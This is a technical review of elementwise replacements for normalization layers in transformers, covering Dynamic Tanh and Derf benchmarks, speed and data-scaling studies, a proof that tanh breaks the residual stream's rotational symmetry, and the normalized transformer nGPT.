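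Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection about depth in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*. DyT leaves the residual stream unbounded, so the stream's values can grow from layer to layer until they saturate the tanh. Their alternative, BHyT, keeps the tanh but computes its scale from each token's spread, so that few coordinates saturate. However, they are promoting a competitor to DyT. Zhu and colleagues also trained an 80-layer LLaMA with DyT to the same loss as RMSNorm, so growth with depth need not prevent training, at least with a tuned α.

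### Is it faster?

DyT doesn't have to compute a statistic over each token's vector, which should save time. Zhu and colleagues timed LLaMA 7B on an Nvidia H100 processor, running 100 passes over a sequence of 4,096 tokens. The RMSNorm layers took 2.1 seconds, and the DyT layers that replaced them took 1.0. The time for the whole model fell by 7.8%, from 14.1 to 13.0 seconds, and training time fell by 8.2%.

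That saving may disappear if the baseline is programmed efficiently. A simple implementation of RMSNorm squares, averages, divides and multiplies in separate steps, and each step reads the data from memory and writes it back. A fused version does everything in one pass, and compilers can often produce one automatically. Zhu and colleagues don't say whether their RMSNorm was fused or compiled.

Chen and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the DyT paper, later wrote comparably fused versions of DyT, Derf and LayerNorm. With vectors of 15,000 numbers, all three took 0.42 milliseconds in the forward pass. In the backward pass, DyT and Derf took 0.73 milliseconds and LayerNorm took 0.74. They did not include RMSNorm in this comparison, but it does less computation than LayerNorm, so a fused version should be at least as fast. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) timed whole training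 steps of a compiled model with 124 million parameters and found that DyT was 0.7% slower than LayerNorm.

DyT can have a larger speed advantage when several processors share one model and split each token's vector between them. RMSNorm then has to sum the squares across processors before it can divide, whereas DyT needs no communication. For vectors of 2,048 numbers, Abouzeid (2026), in *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, found that DyT layers ran about 3.2 times as fast as RMSNorm layers on one processor and 9.4 times as fast on eight. These ratios cover only the normalization layers, and RMSNorm needs no communication either if every processor holds the full vector. On a single processor, most of DyT's speed advantage would probably disappear against a well-programmed, fused RMSNorm, but confirming this would take a direct test.

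### Derf, a stronger replacement

Dynamic erf, or Derf, came out of the search for a better function by Chen and colleagues, first published in December 2025. It computes

Derf(x) = γ ⊙ erf(αx + s) + β

where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve obtained by rescaling the cumulative distribution of a Gaussian, and s is a learned shift, one number per layer. Erf is steeper than tanh at zero and flattens sooner. It reaches 99% of its limit at an input of 1.82, whereas tanh needs 2.65.

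Chen and colleagues searched only functions with the properties that had helped ViT-B: roughly centred on zero, bounded, sensitive to small inputs and monotonic (always rising or always falling). The direction hardly matters, since −erf reached 82.5% accuracy and erf 82.6%. Boundedness matters more, since a straight line fails on its own but reached 82.2% when clipped at −1 and 1. Mixing erf with a straight line lowered accuracy by 0.3 points when the line had a weight of 10%, and training failed at 50%.

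They then compared 16 functions with these properties on ViT-B and two DiT models, and erf came first on all three. Part of its lead comes from the shift s, which raises ViT-B's accuracy from 82.6% to 82.8%. Stretching tanh to match erf as closely as possible gave 82.7% on ViT-B and an FID of 45.1 on DiT-L, compared with 43.9 for Derf. The exact shape of the curve therefore seems to matter for image generation.

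Choosing the winner by its results on three models makes those results look a little too good. The other models in the table weren't used to make the choice.

| Model and measure | Usual normalization | DyT | Derf |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, accuracy (used in the search) | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| ViT-L, accuracy | 83.1% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| DiT-XL, FID (lower is better) | 19.94 | 20.83 | 18.92 |
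| wav2vec 2.0 Large, validation loss | 1.92 | 1.91 | 1.90 |
| HyenaDNA, accuracy | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.7% |
| GPT-2 (124M), validation loss | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |

Derf still performs best on the new models except GPT-2, where it ties with LayerNorm. DyT does worse than LayerNorm on GPT-2, even though Chen and colleagues tried several starting values of α for both DyT and Derf. The LayerNorm and DyT results for images and speech match the 2025 results to the last published digit, so they don't count as a replication.

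Chen and colleagues asked whether Derf's gains come from fitting the training data better or from generalizing better. After training, they switched off all random regularization and measured the loss on the training set. Normalization had the lowest loss in all ten models, followed by Derf and then DyT. For ViT-L, the losses were 0.2034, 0.2066 and 0.2083. Since Derf fits the training data less well than normalization but does as well or better on new data, it must generalize better.

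Chen and colleagues explain that DyT and Derf limit how closely a network can fit its training set because they apply one fixed curve to every token, whereas a normalization layer adapts to each one. The measurements support better generalization, but Chen and colleagues didn't separately test whether the fixed curve causes it. If it does, the benefit should be greatest when a network sees the same data many times, as the ViTs did over 300 passes through ImageNet. The benefit should shrink, or become a disadvantage, when fresh data are plentiful.

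### When data are scarce and when they are plentiful

Verma varied the amount of data directly, training GPT-2-style models with 64 million to 3.78 billion parameters on 1 million to 118 million tokens of Wikipedia text. He ran each configuration for 5,000 steps with three random seeds. The table gives the change in validation loss when DyT replaces LayerNorm, so a negative number means DyT had the lower loss.

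| Parameters | 1M tokens | 10M tokens | 118M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64M | −27.3% | +5.9% | +18.8% |
| 124M | −9.6% | −12.3% | +12.8% |
| 354M | +4.3% | −24.1% | +13.4% |
| 1.3B | +2.1% | −1.8% | +10.4% |
| 3.78B | +1.7% | not run | +27.9% |

At 64M parameters, 5,000 steps process about 164 million tokens, which amounts to 164 passes over the smallest dataset and 1.4 over the largest. On the smallest, the LayerNorm model memorized the text almost completely, with a training loss of 0.12 and a final validation loss of 9.38. The DyT model had a training loss of 2.47 and a final validation loss of 6.82. The same pattern appeared on web text, where DyT's validation loss was 31.7% lower than LayerNorm's at 1 million tokens and 14.6% higher at 118 million.

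Both models behind the 27.3% gain were poor. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, DyT's validation loss of 6.82 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 900 for the correct token, and LayerNorm's 9.38 to 1 in 12,000. Stopping the LayerNorm model before it memorized the text would probably have removed much of the difference. Verma expects that a well-chosen amount of dropout, another standard remedy that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, would match or beat DyT on either dataset. DyT's penalty at 118 million tokens matters more in practice, since both models had learned something by then. The typical probability of the correct token was about 1 in 38 with LayerNorm and 1 in 75 with DyT.

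Verma attributes the reversal to saturation. He counts a coordinate as saturated when |αx| exceeds 2. At that threshold, |tanh(αx)| is 0.96 and the slope is 93% below its maximum, so the block receives little more than the coordinate's sign. At 64M parameters, 49% of the values were saturated after training on 1 million tokens and 23% after training on 118 million. He argues that saturation limits what the network can store, which prevents memorization when data are scarce but hinders learning when data are plentiful. Replacing tanh with a hard clip gave the same reversal (−33.4% and +25.6%).

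The larger models don't fit this account well. At 3.78B parameters, 50% of values were saturated with 1 million tokens, and DyT brought no benefit. With 118 million tokens, 80% were saturated and DyT did the most harm, though that penalty isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Verma proposed that DyT helps when more than 43% of values are saturated. This rule classified 9 of 12 cases correctly, but only half when he set the threshold on some model sizes and tested it on another.

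The results also depend on the starting value of α. Verma's main runs started at 2.0, four times the usual default. At 64M parameters and 118 million tokens, the penalty was 42.0% with a starting value of 0.5, 18.8% with 2.0 and 15.5% with 3.0. He takes this as evidence for his explanation because he thinks a larger α loosens the bound. But tanh(αx) passes his saturation threshold at |x| = 2/α, so for the same inputs a larger α saturates more coordinates.

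A larger α also makes the curve steeper around zero, which amplifies small inputs. Verma's description of his models doesn't mention the embedding multiplier that Zhu and colleagues added to LLaMA, so the larger α may simply have made up for weak inputs. For the 3.78B model, a starting α of 2.0 may have been too large and could have caused much of the saturation. That model has 3,072 coordinates, and for widths on either side of that, Zhu and colleagues found that the best starting values were 0.8 to 1.0 before attention and 0.2 to 0.5 elsewhere.

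### Verma's checks on Llama and ViT

Verma repeated the test on Llama-style models of about 89 million parameters. DyT lowered the loss by 25.6% with 1 million training tokens and raised it by 59.1% with 118 million. Two of the six DyT runs, one at each data size, failed to train and stayed at a training loss of about 7.4. The failed run at 118 million tokens inflates the 59.1% figure.

He traced the failures to SwiGLU, the type of MLP used in Llama, which multiplies two sets of activations together and can produce large values. With an MLP that lacks this multiplication, all three seeds trained, but their average loss was 4.48, compared with 3.54 for the normalized Llama. SwiGLU doesn't always prevent DyT from training, since DyT trained reliably in much larger LLaMA models.

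The ViT check used a model with 5.2 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images. DyT reached 81.2% accuracy and LayerNorm 72.4%, which fits the idea that DyT helps when a network can memorize its data. But each setting had a single run, and 81.2% was the best result from five starting values for α. When α started at 2.0, the value in Verma's main language runs, DyT's accuracy was 44.3%.

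### Short runs and long runs

Verma's penalty of 18.8% is hard to reconcile with the LLaMA results, where Dynamic Tanh causes almost no penalty. The ratio of training data to parameters can't explain the difference. The highest ratio in Verma's study is 1.84 tokens per parameter, far below the roughly 20 he cites as compute-optimal. The LLaMA models range from about 3 tokens per parameter at 70B to 29 at 7B. If the penalty kept growing with this ratio, it should have been largest for LLaMA 7B, but that model's loss was only 0.01 higher with Dynamic Tanh.

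In an independent test, Abouzeid trained Llama-style models with 1 billion parameters on about 1 billion tokens, with three seeds each. When trained with AdamW, the standard optimizer, the models reached a validation loss of 3.88 with RMSNorm, 4.20 with DyT and 4.19 with Derf. DyT was stable in all three runs, but its loss was clearly higher than RMSNorm's. Its α started at 0.5 before attention and 0.3 elsewhere, lower than the 1.0 and 0.5 that Zhu and colleagues found best for this width, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

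The language-model tests with the most data per parameter line up by the length of training:

| Test | Tokens processed | Extra loss with DyT |
|---|---|---|
| Verma, 64M, 5,000 steps | 0.16 billion | 0.68 |
| Verma, 64M, 10,000 steps | 0.33 billion | 0.36 |
| Abouzeid, 1B, AdamW | 1 billion | 0.32 |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-2, 124M | 147 billion | 0.03 |
| Zhu and colleagues, LLaMA 7B | 200 billion | 0.01 |

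These tests also differ in model, data and tuning, and the last row gives training loss instead of validation loss. Only the two teams with the smallest gaps searched for a good α. The cleanest comparison is between Verma's two runs, where doubling the number of steps roughly halved the gap. Much of the penalty therefore looks like slow learning, which would also delay memorization on a small dataset.

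Slow learning can't be the only difference, though. Verma measured the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions they use. It was 198 in the 64M DyT model trained on 118 million tokens. When he stopped training a LayerNorm model early, at about the same validation loss, its effective rank was 296. So the DyT network seems to spread its information over fewer directions than a LayerNorm network with a similar loss.

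The choice of optimizer can matter as much as the function. Abouzeid also trained with Muon, a newer optimizer that equalizes the strength of each weight update across directions. DyT's gap to RMSNorm shrank to 0.22, but Derf's grew from 0.31 to 0.97. The weights grew about twice as fast under Muon as under AdamW, and in a late layer 83% of Derf's values were saturated (above 99% of the limit), compared with 10% under AdamW. Training never crashed, so the problem could easily go unnoticed in a short trial. Starting α at 0.3 instead of 0.5 cut Derf's gap to 0.19.

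The evidence for DyT in large language models comes from the four LLaMA runs by Zhu and colleagues. The independent tests by Verma and Abouzeid used models with at most 3.78 billion parameters. All these teams trained their language models specifically for these comparisons, and none used more than 200 billion tokens.

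## Does Dynamic Tanh break the rotational symmetry of the residual stream?

Yes, Dynamic Tanh breaks the symmetry. A pre-norm transformer with RMSNorm computes the same function when we rotate the residual stream, because the rotation commutes with the normalization and the next weight matrix cancels it. Dynamic Tanh applies a tanh to each coordinate, which commutes only with the orthogonal matrices that reorder coordinates or flip their signs.

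The gain and bias are not the obstacle, since the next block can absorb both, as with LayerNorm. That leaves tanh(αx). If we rotate the stream by Q, the block receives tanh(αQx) instead of tanh(αx). The next matrix can restore the old computation if the new input is always some fixed invertible matrix R times the old one:

tanh(αQx) = R · tanh(αx) for every x

R may differ from Q, so we have to find out which orthogonal matrices Q have any such R at all.

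### Why only signed permutations pass

Near zero, tanh(z) = z − z³/3 + …, with odd powers only. Row i of the left side is therefore

α Σⱼ Qᵢⱼxⱼ − (α³/3)(Σⱼ Qᵢⱼxⱼ)³ + …

and row i of the right side is

α Σⱼ Rᵢⱼxⱼ − (α³/3) Σⱼ Rᵢⱼxⱼ³ + …

Two sides that agree for every x also agree for small x, so the coefficients of each power must match. The linear terms give R = Q. With that, the cubic terms require

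(Σⱼ Qᵢⱼxⱼ)³ = Σⱼ Qᵢⱼxⱼ³

Expanding the cube on the left gives a term 3Qᵢⱼ²Qᵢₖ xⱼ²xₖ for every pair of different coordinates j and k. The right side has no mixed terms, so these must all vanish, which means no row of Q can have two non-zero entries. Each row of an orthogonal matrix has length one, so its single non-zero entry is 1 or −1, and Q is a signed permutation. Conversely, every signed permutation satisfies the equation, because the same function applies to every coordinate and tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

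The proof barely uses the assumption that Q is orthogonal. The unmixed cubic terms give Qᵢⱼ³ = Qᵢⱼ, so every entry of Q must be 0, 1 or −1. A tanh therefore rules out stretching the stream as well as rotating it.

This applies a known result about tanh to the stream. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) defined the intertwiner group of an elementwise function σ as the set of invertible matrices A for which some invertible B satisfies σ(Ax) = Bσ(x). For ReLU, this group contains permutations combined with positive rescaling. In *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2024) used the 2022 paper's technique to recover the signed permutations for tanh, a result they credit to earlier work on ordinary tanh networks.

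Even a quite different set of weights cannot make up for a rotation in a network with one layer of tanh units, none of them redundant. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) contains an elementary proof that if two such networks compute the same function, their units are the same up to order and sign. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) settles the same question for tanh networks with many layers, extending a proof by Fefferman.

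The shallow theorem applies to the end of a DyT transformer, where the last DyT layer and the unembedding form a one-layer tanh network whose input is the residual stream. If the stream vectors fill a region of space and every coordinate affects the scores, no choice of unembedding, gain, bias or α can reproduce the original scores from a rotated stream. Neither theorem covers attention, so neither extends to the whole transformer.

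### From a continuum to a finite set

The orthogonal matrices form a continuous family with d(d−1)/2 free parameters, or 818,560 for a stream of 1,280 coordinates. There are only finitely many signed permutations, and none of them mixes two coordinates. Each coordinate can keep or flip its sign, and the coordinates can go in any order, so there are 2^d · d! signed permutations. This is 384 for d = 4 and a number with about 3,800 digits for d = 1,280.

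The proof holds for any nonzero α, so every DyT layer in a network allows the same matrices, even though each has its own α. The skip path forces all layers to share one transformation, and a signed permutation of the stream can serve as that transformation. With the weights adjusted to match, it is still an exact symmetry of the whole network. DyT therefore fixes the axes up to order and sign, which makes the stream's coordinates privileged by architecture.

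SliceGPT and QuaRot, which rotate trained models to compress them, therefore cannot rotate a DyT model without extra computation. One could store a rotated stream and rotate it back before each tanh, but each DyT layer would then need an extra d × d matrix, which adds about 1.6 million multiplications per token when d is 1,280.

Replacing tanh with another nonlinear elementwise function would also break the symmetry. A function that commutes with every rotation must return x times a factor that depends only on the length of x. If the function is also elementwise, its first output can't change when x₂ changes, so the factor must be constant and the function is linear. *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations* (Pacini, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proves a much more general version. One consequence is that if a network with elementwise activations respects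 rotations exactly, its features must stay the same when its input rotates, rather than rotate with it.

In the ViT-B tests by Zhu et al. and Chen et al., training failed with a linear function, so the compression of large values that made training possible there also breaks the residual stream's rotational symmetry.

### Derf loses the sign flips

Derf also commutes with permutations, because the shift s in erf(αx + s) is the same for every coordinate. It does not commute with sign flips. With α = 1 and s = 0.1, an input of 0.5 gives 0.60 and an input of −0.5 gives −0.43, so reversing a sign in the next matrix no longer cancels a sign flip in the stream. This fits the classification by Pacini and colleagues, in which odd functions commute with signed permutations, while continuous functions in general commute only with unsigned ones.

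A bias after the function can't restore the sign-flip symmetry when s is nonzero. The symmetry requires constants a and b such that erf(s − αx) = a · erf(s + αx) + b for all x. Letting x go to plus and minus infinity forces a = −1 and b = 0, and the equation then holds only if s = 0.

An offset in the stream can compensate for the shift s in Derf. If we replace a coordinate x with −x − 2s/α, the argument of erf becomes −(αx + s), and the output changes sign. The required offset varies from layer to layer with s and α, but the embedding and the output biases of the blocks can supply it. So a Derf network with output biases keeps the sign flips, combined with offsets. One without output biases, such as a standard LLaMA, keeps only the permutations unless s/α is the same in every layer.

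### How large is the break?

The proof would hold even if every input were tiny, so it doesn't show how large the effect is. The vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2, so each is a rotation of the other. Both also have a root mean square of 1, so RMSNorm without its gain returns them unchanged. The table gives their lengths after tanh(αx).

| α | Length from (2, 0, 0, 0) | Length from (1, 1, 1, 1) | Ratio |
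|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.197 | 0.199 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.52 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

For small α, the relative gap between the two lengths is close to α², so dividing α by 10 divides the gap by about 100. In full saturation, every non-zero coordinate contributes 1 to the squared length, and the ratio of the lengths approaches the square root of the number of coordinates. That square root is 2 here and would be about 36 for d = 1,280.

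DyISRU, which Stollenwerk derived as the elementwise counterpart of RMSNorm, does no better in principle. With its constant b set to 3, it maps (2, 0, 0, 0) to a vector of length 1.51 and (1, 1, 1, 1) to one of length 2.00. To match RMSNorm, b would have to equal the sum of the squares of the other coordinates, which is 3 for each coordinate of (1, 1, 1, 1) but 0 for the nonzero coordinate of (2, 0, 0, 0).

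A vector with one non-zero coordinate is an extreme case. Suppose instead that all coordinates independently follow the same normal distribution, that α is 1 divided by their standard deviation, and that Q mixes many of them. The best single matrix R then reproduces about 87% of the variance of tanh(αQx). With an α ten times smaller, it reproduces 99.99%. The symmetry therefore holds approximately for ordinary coordinates, and the large violations come from outliers.

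Trained networks don't appear to stay in the near-linear range. Zhu and colleagues found that α tracked the inputs in their tests, and Verma measured saturation, though with an unusually high starting α.

To measure how a broken symmetry affects accuracy, Godfrey and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with ReLU to about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, then multiplied the inputs of one ReLU layer by a random matrix. They froze everything up to that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random members of the intertwiner group did, so the later layers couldn't learn to compensate for the rotation. The size of the drop doesn't carry over to DyT, because that network had no skip connections and ReLU discards all negative inputs.

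### Tanh on the branch and tanh on the skip path

In a pre-norm network, the tanh acts only on the branch, while in the two wav2vec speech models it probably acts on the skip path. The exact symmetry is the same in both cases, but the tanh affects the stream very differently.

Suppose a coordinate holds 5 for one token and 100 for another, with α = γ = 1, β = 0 and blocks that add nothing. With the tanh on the branch, the stream still holds 5 and 100 at every depth, although each block receives almost exactly 1 for both tokens. A later layer with α = 0.01 would still receive different values, 0.05 and 0.76. With the tanh on the skip path, both values become almost exactly 1 at the first pass, and no later layer can recover the difference. They then shrink to 0.76 at the second pass and about 0.25 at the twenty-fourth, which is the number of passes in wav2vec 2.0 Base.

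A recurrent tanh network treats its units in the same way. It carries a state from one time step to the next by computing

h_t = tanh(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b)

where x_t is the new input, so the tanh squashes the whole state at every step. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues cite studies that found similar symmetries, permutations and rescalings, in recurrent networks. One difference is that the matrix W mixes the units between one tanh and the next. A tanh on a transformer's skip path meets coordinate 417 again at the next pass, with only the block's output added, which ties the stream to its axes even more directly.

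The position of Dynamic Tanh also determines whether a large stream vector can lie along a single axis. With all gains at 1 and no bias, Dynamic Tanh on the skip path keeps every coordinate between −1 and 1, so a stream vector of length 10 needs at least 100 non-zero coordinates. If Dynamic Tanh is on the branch instead, a stream vector of length 10 can lie along one axis, but each block then receives an input of length at most 1.

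In the speech models, however, the layer that the tanh replaced was not fully symmetric. With post-norm order, the skip path carries γ ⊙ n, where n is the normalized vector, and no matrix follows on that path to absorb γ. If the gains in γ differ between coordinates, LayerNorm already makes a post-norm stream depend on its axes, and the tanh adds a second dependence. In a pre-norm model, the gains can be folded into the next matrix, so DyT itself removes the symmetry.

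In image networks, the position of the nonlinearity may also affect whether single units are interpretable. Godfrey and colleagues found that single units were more interpretable than rotated mixtures of them in a ResNet-50 with a ReLU on its skip path, but not in a version without that ReLU.

### Why saturation favours spreading

Broken symmetry means that the training loss can depend on how features lie relative to the axes, but features won't necessarily move onto the axes. The tanh formula suggests pressures both toward and away from the axes. The discussion below derives these pressures from the formula, and no published experiment has separated them in a DyT transformer.

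Consider a feature with strength s along a direction u of length one, with nothing else in the stream. For small αs, the squared length of what the block receives is

‖tanh(αsu)‖² ≈ α²s² − (2/3)α⁴s⁴ · (u₁⁴ + … + u_d⁴)

The sum of fourth powers is 1 if the feature lies on an axis and 1/d if it is spread evenly over all coordinates. The block therefore receives the least signal from a feature on an axis and the most from one spread evenly. Multiplied by d, the sum is the kurtosis of the direction, except that the mean is not subtracted. The next table shows how large the difference in signal becomes for strong features when α = 0.5 and the feature is spread equally over a given number of coordinates.

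| Coordinates used | Length received, strength 10 | Length received, strength 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 3.81 | 4.82 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 7.62 |
| 1,280 | 4.97 | 9.75 |

The block receives almost the same signal from a feature of strength 10 as from one of strength 20 if the feature lies on a single coordinate, but doubling the strength nearly doubles the signal if the feature is spread over the whole stream. If a later block's computation depends on the feature's strength, training should therefore favour spreading it. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* found that DyT lowered the largest activations of a LLaMA model, which is compatible with training favouring spread-out features but doesn't establish it.

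The model can cope with saturation without spreading a feature across coordinates. The blocks could write the feature more weakly, so that it stays in the straight part of the curve, and later weights could amplify it. Many features may also only need to be on or off, in which case saturation does little harm.

Saturation also weakens the training signal that could correct it. At αx = 5, the slope of tanh is about 0.0002 times its maximum, so almost no gradient flows back through the branch to that coordinate. A feature that ends up on one axis early in training could stay there even if spreading it across several axes would lower the loss.

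### Why blocks may favour alignment

Clipping can be useful because it turns a feature of varying strength into a nearly binary signal. When the feature lies along a coordinate axis, the block receives a value near 1 or −1 whatever the feature's exact strength. Spreading the feature over many coordinates loses this effect, because each value is then small enough for tanh to be nearly linear. An MLP can produce such binary signals with its own elementwise function. Attention computes its queries, keys and values as linear functions of its input, so a tanh before it adds clipping that RMSNorm and a matrix can't provide.

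Features that share coordinates also interfere with each other. If two features contribute a and b to the same coordinate, the cubic term contains (a + b)³ = a³ + 3a²b + 3ab² + b³. The two middle terms make the response to one feature depend on the other.

Dynamic Tanh can make features interfere with each other when they don't lie along the coordinate axes. In a residual stream with two coordinates and α = 1, two features of strength 2 might point along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. When only the first is active, the stream is (1.41, 1.41), the tanh turns it into (0.89, 0.89), and projecting the result onto (1, 1)/√2 gives 1.26. When both are active, the stream is (2.83, 0), the tanh turns it into (0.99, 0), and the same projection gives 0.70, which is 44% lower. If each feature has its own axis, both projections are 0.96 whether or not the other feature is active. This creates pressure to align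 features with the axes. With α = 0.1 the interference is only about 2%, so this pressure, like the pressure to spread, grows with saturation.

In a wide stream, however, features can also avoid most of the interference if each is spread thinly over many coordinates. Suppose many features together produce 1,280 independent, normally distributed coordinates, with αx at a standard deviation of 1. The cross-terms then average out, so that every feature's reading is multiplied by about 0.61 and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17 is added along any direction. A feature for which αs is 5 would have a reading of about 3.0, give or take 0.17. On an axis of its own, its reading would be 1.0, with no noise from the other features. Which arrangement is better for the network depends on what the next block computes and on how many features there are, since at most d of them can have an axis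 each.

### Why symmetry doesn't decide between them

Suppose a smooth loss depends only on a feature's direction u and is unchanged by signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. Then the loss is stationary at the axes. At the first axis, for example, flipping the signs of all the other coordinates leaves the axis fixed but reverses every direction in which u can start to move away from it. The slope in each of those directions must therefore equal its own negative, so it is zero. The loss is also stationary at the diagonals whose coordinates all have equal magnitude, such as (1, 1, …, 1)/√d. Reordering the coordinates leaves that diagonal fixed, so the loss must change at the same rate with each coordinate. Moving u away from the diagonal raises some coordinates and lowers others by the same total, to first order, so the slope is again zero.

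The axes and the diagonals are both special directions, but symmetry doesn't determine which are minima of the loss and which are maxima. If the loss contains a small term c · (u₁⁴ + … + u_d⁴), a positive c favours the diagonals and a negative c favours the axes. The same network could have a positive c for one feature and a negative c for another. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) writes that with elementwise functions in general, activations may align with the privileged directions or "anti-align" with them, and he reports that they do one or the other in his small autoencoders.

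*Contravariance Theory* offers a possible argument for alignment. It concerns two networks that solve the same task, neither larger than necessary. If a linear map relates their activations both before and after a layer of elementwise functions, then every coordinate whose nonlinearity the task uses in one network must match a single coordinate in the other. Harder tasks use more coordinates in this way, so the paper concludes that hard tasks cause privileged axes. Its main theorems cover ReLU and softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU.

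The proof at the start of this section gives the idealized version for DyT's tanh. If one network's stream is a matrix E times the other's, and their tanh outputs are also related by a matrix, the same comparison of linear and cubic terms shows that each row of E has one non-zero entry. But this concerns agreement between networks, so it doesn't show that each coordinate holds a single feature. Two DyT networks could match coordinate by coordinate even if each coordinate held a mixture of a hundred features, as long as the mixture was the same in both networks.

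## How does the normalized transformer (nGPT) work, and does it single out coordinates?

DyT ties the residual stream to its axes by applying a curved function to each coordinate. The normalized transformer, or nGPT, gives each coordinate its own learned numbers but applies no such function to the stream. Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia introduced the design in *nGPT* (October 2024).

nGPT removes every LayerNorm and RMSNorm layer. Instead, each nGPT layer rescales vectors to length one at six points, whereas a standard transformer layer normalizes at two.

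### Keeping vectors at length one

All six steps use the same function:

Norm(x) = x / ‖x‖

The result has length 1, whereas RMSNorm would give length √d. In a stream of 1,024 coordinates, a typical coordinate is therefore about 0.03 in size instead of 1. Norm has no gain, and *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) lists this lack of trainable parameters among the main differences from a standard transformer.

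nGPT also normalizes its weights. A matrix that reads from the stream contains one vector of d numbers for each of its outputs, and a matrix that writes to the stream contains one for each of its inputs. After every training step, nGPT rescales all these vectors to length one, along with the input and output embeddings of every token. Each output of a reading matrix is then the cosine of the angle between the stream vector and a weight vector, so it lies between −1 and 1. Because the weights can't grow, nGPT needs no weight decay, the usual method of keeping them small.

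### A step across the sphere

The attention block updates the stream like this:

h_A = Norm(ATTN(h))

h ← Norm(h + α_A ⊙ (h_A − h))

The attention block takes h as input without normalizing it first, since h already has length one. The stream then moves part of the way from h towards the block's output h_A, and the outer Norm rescales the result to length one. The MLP block does the same with its own output h_M and vector α_M.

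The vectors α_A and α_M contain the eigen learning rates, one learned step size per residual coordinate. DyT's α is a single number per layer. If coordinate i has a rate of 0.2, its new value before the outer Norm is 0.8 times the old value plus 0.2 times the block's value. A standard transformer would add the block's output to the full old value.

Every rate starts at 0.05. After training, the attention rates averaged 0.25 and the MLP rates 0.37 in a 24-layer model, compared with 0.20 and 0.32 in a 36-layer model. Each block therefore moves the stream only a modest part of the way to its target.

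Vectors of length one lie on a sphere in d dimensions (a hypersphere), where the shortest path between two points is an arc. Spherical interpolation moves a point along that arc by a chosen fraction of the angle. nGPT instead moves the point in a straight line and projects the result back onto the sphere. When all coordinates have the same rate, the new point lies on the same arc, though not quite as far along. If h and h_A are perpendicular and the rate is 0.25, nGPT turns h by 18.4 degrees and spherical interpolation turns it by 22.5. Loshchilov and colleagues found that spherical interpolation lowered the loss by only 0.08% and took 10% more time per step.

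With unequal rates, the new point still lies on the sphere but generally not on the arc between h and h_A. Loshchilov and colleagues justify unequal rates by comparing the update to a step in numerical optimization. They treat h − h_A as a gradient g and write the step as h − Bg, where B is a d × d matrix. Some optimization methods choose B to take longer steps in some directions than others. nGPT keeps only the diagonal of B, and those d numbers are the eigen learning rates ("eigen" is German for "own"). This is an analogy, because the forward pass doesn't compute the gradient of the training loss.

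### Restoring the scale

Cosines between unrelated vectors are small in high dimensions, about 0.025 in absolute value when d is 1,024. Cosines this small would leave parts of the network with almost no effect, so nGPT multiplies them by learned scaling factors in three places.

In attention, nGPT normalizes each query and key to length one, an older technique called QK normalization, and multiplies their entries by learned factors s_qk. It also multiplies each query–key dot product by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a query, while a standard transformer divides by it.

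In the MLP, factors s_u and s_ν scale the two sets of activations that SwiGLU multiplies together. nGPT also multiplies the set that goes through SwiGLU's nonlinear function by √d. Otherwise, these values would be so close to zero that the function would be almost linear.

At the output, nGPT multiplies each vocabulary token's score by its own learned factor in s_z. Without these factors, the scores would stay between −1 and 1, and a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens could not give any token a probability above about 0.02%. The factors averaged about 60 in the model used for most of the ablation tests.

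| Learned vector | Number of entries | What each entry multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| α_A, α_M | d | the step of one residual coordinate |
| s_qk | d_k per attention head | one entry of the queries and keys |
| s_u, s_ν | width of the MLP | one MLP neuron |
| s_z | size of the vocabulary | the score of one token |

Only the eigen learning rates act on residual coordinates.

### The speed claims of 2024

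Loshchilov and colleagues trained models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on OpenWebText, a public text collection, and compared them with standard transformers of the same size. nGPT needed about 4 times fewer tokens to reach the same loss when each training text was 1,000 tokens long, 10 times fewer at 4,000 and 20 times fewer at 8,000. For example, with texts of 4,000 tokens, the nGPT model with 1 billion parameters took 20,000 steps to reach a loss that the standard model reached after 200,000 steps, or about 400 billion tokens.

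Each step took 80% longer at 4,000 tokens and 60% longer at 8,000, so the speedup in actual time was closer to 6 times and 12 times, respectively. Loshchilov and colleagues attribute the extra time partly to the additional normalizations and partly to their code, which did not yet fuse the normalizations with other operations.

They also found that many attention matrices in the standard models, unlike those in nGPT, had nearly degenerated, meaning that they used only some of the available directions. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) offer another possible reason for faster training in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*. If a standard transformer adds L unrelated vectors of length one to its stream, the sum has a length of about √L, so later blocks must write larger outputs to have the same influence. In nGPT, the stream's length stays constant,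 so later blocks don't need larger outputs.

### Smaller gains in independent tests

Franke and colleagues also tested the speed claims. They trained models with 0.5 billion parameters on 5 to 70 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a much larger text collection, and tuned each design's settings. nGPT beat the standard transformer at every training budget, but its advantage was much smaller than reported in 2024. nGPT reached the same loss 1.8 times as fast as a baseline without QK normalization and 1.29 times as fast as one with it.

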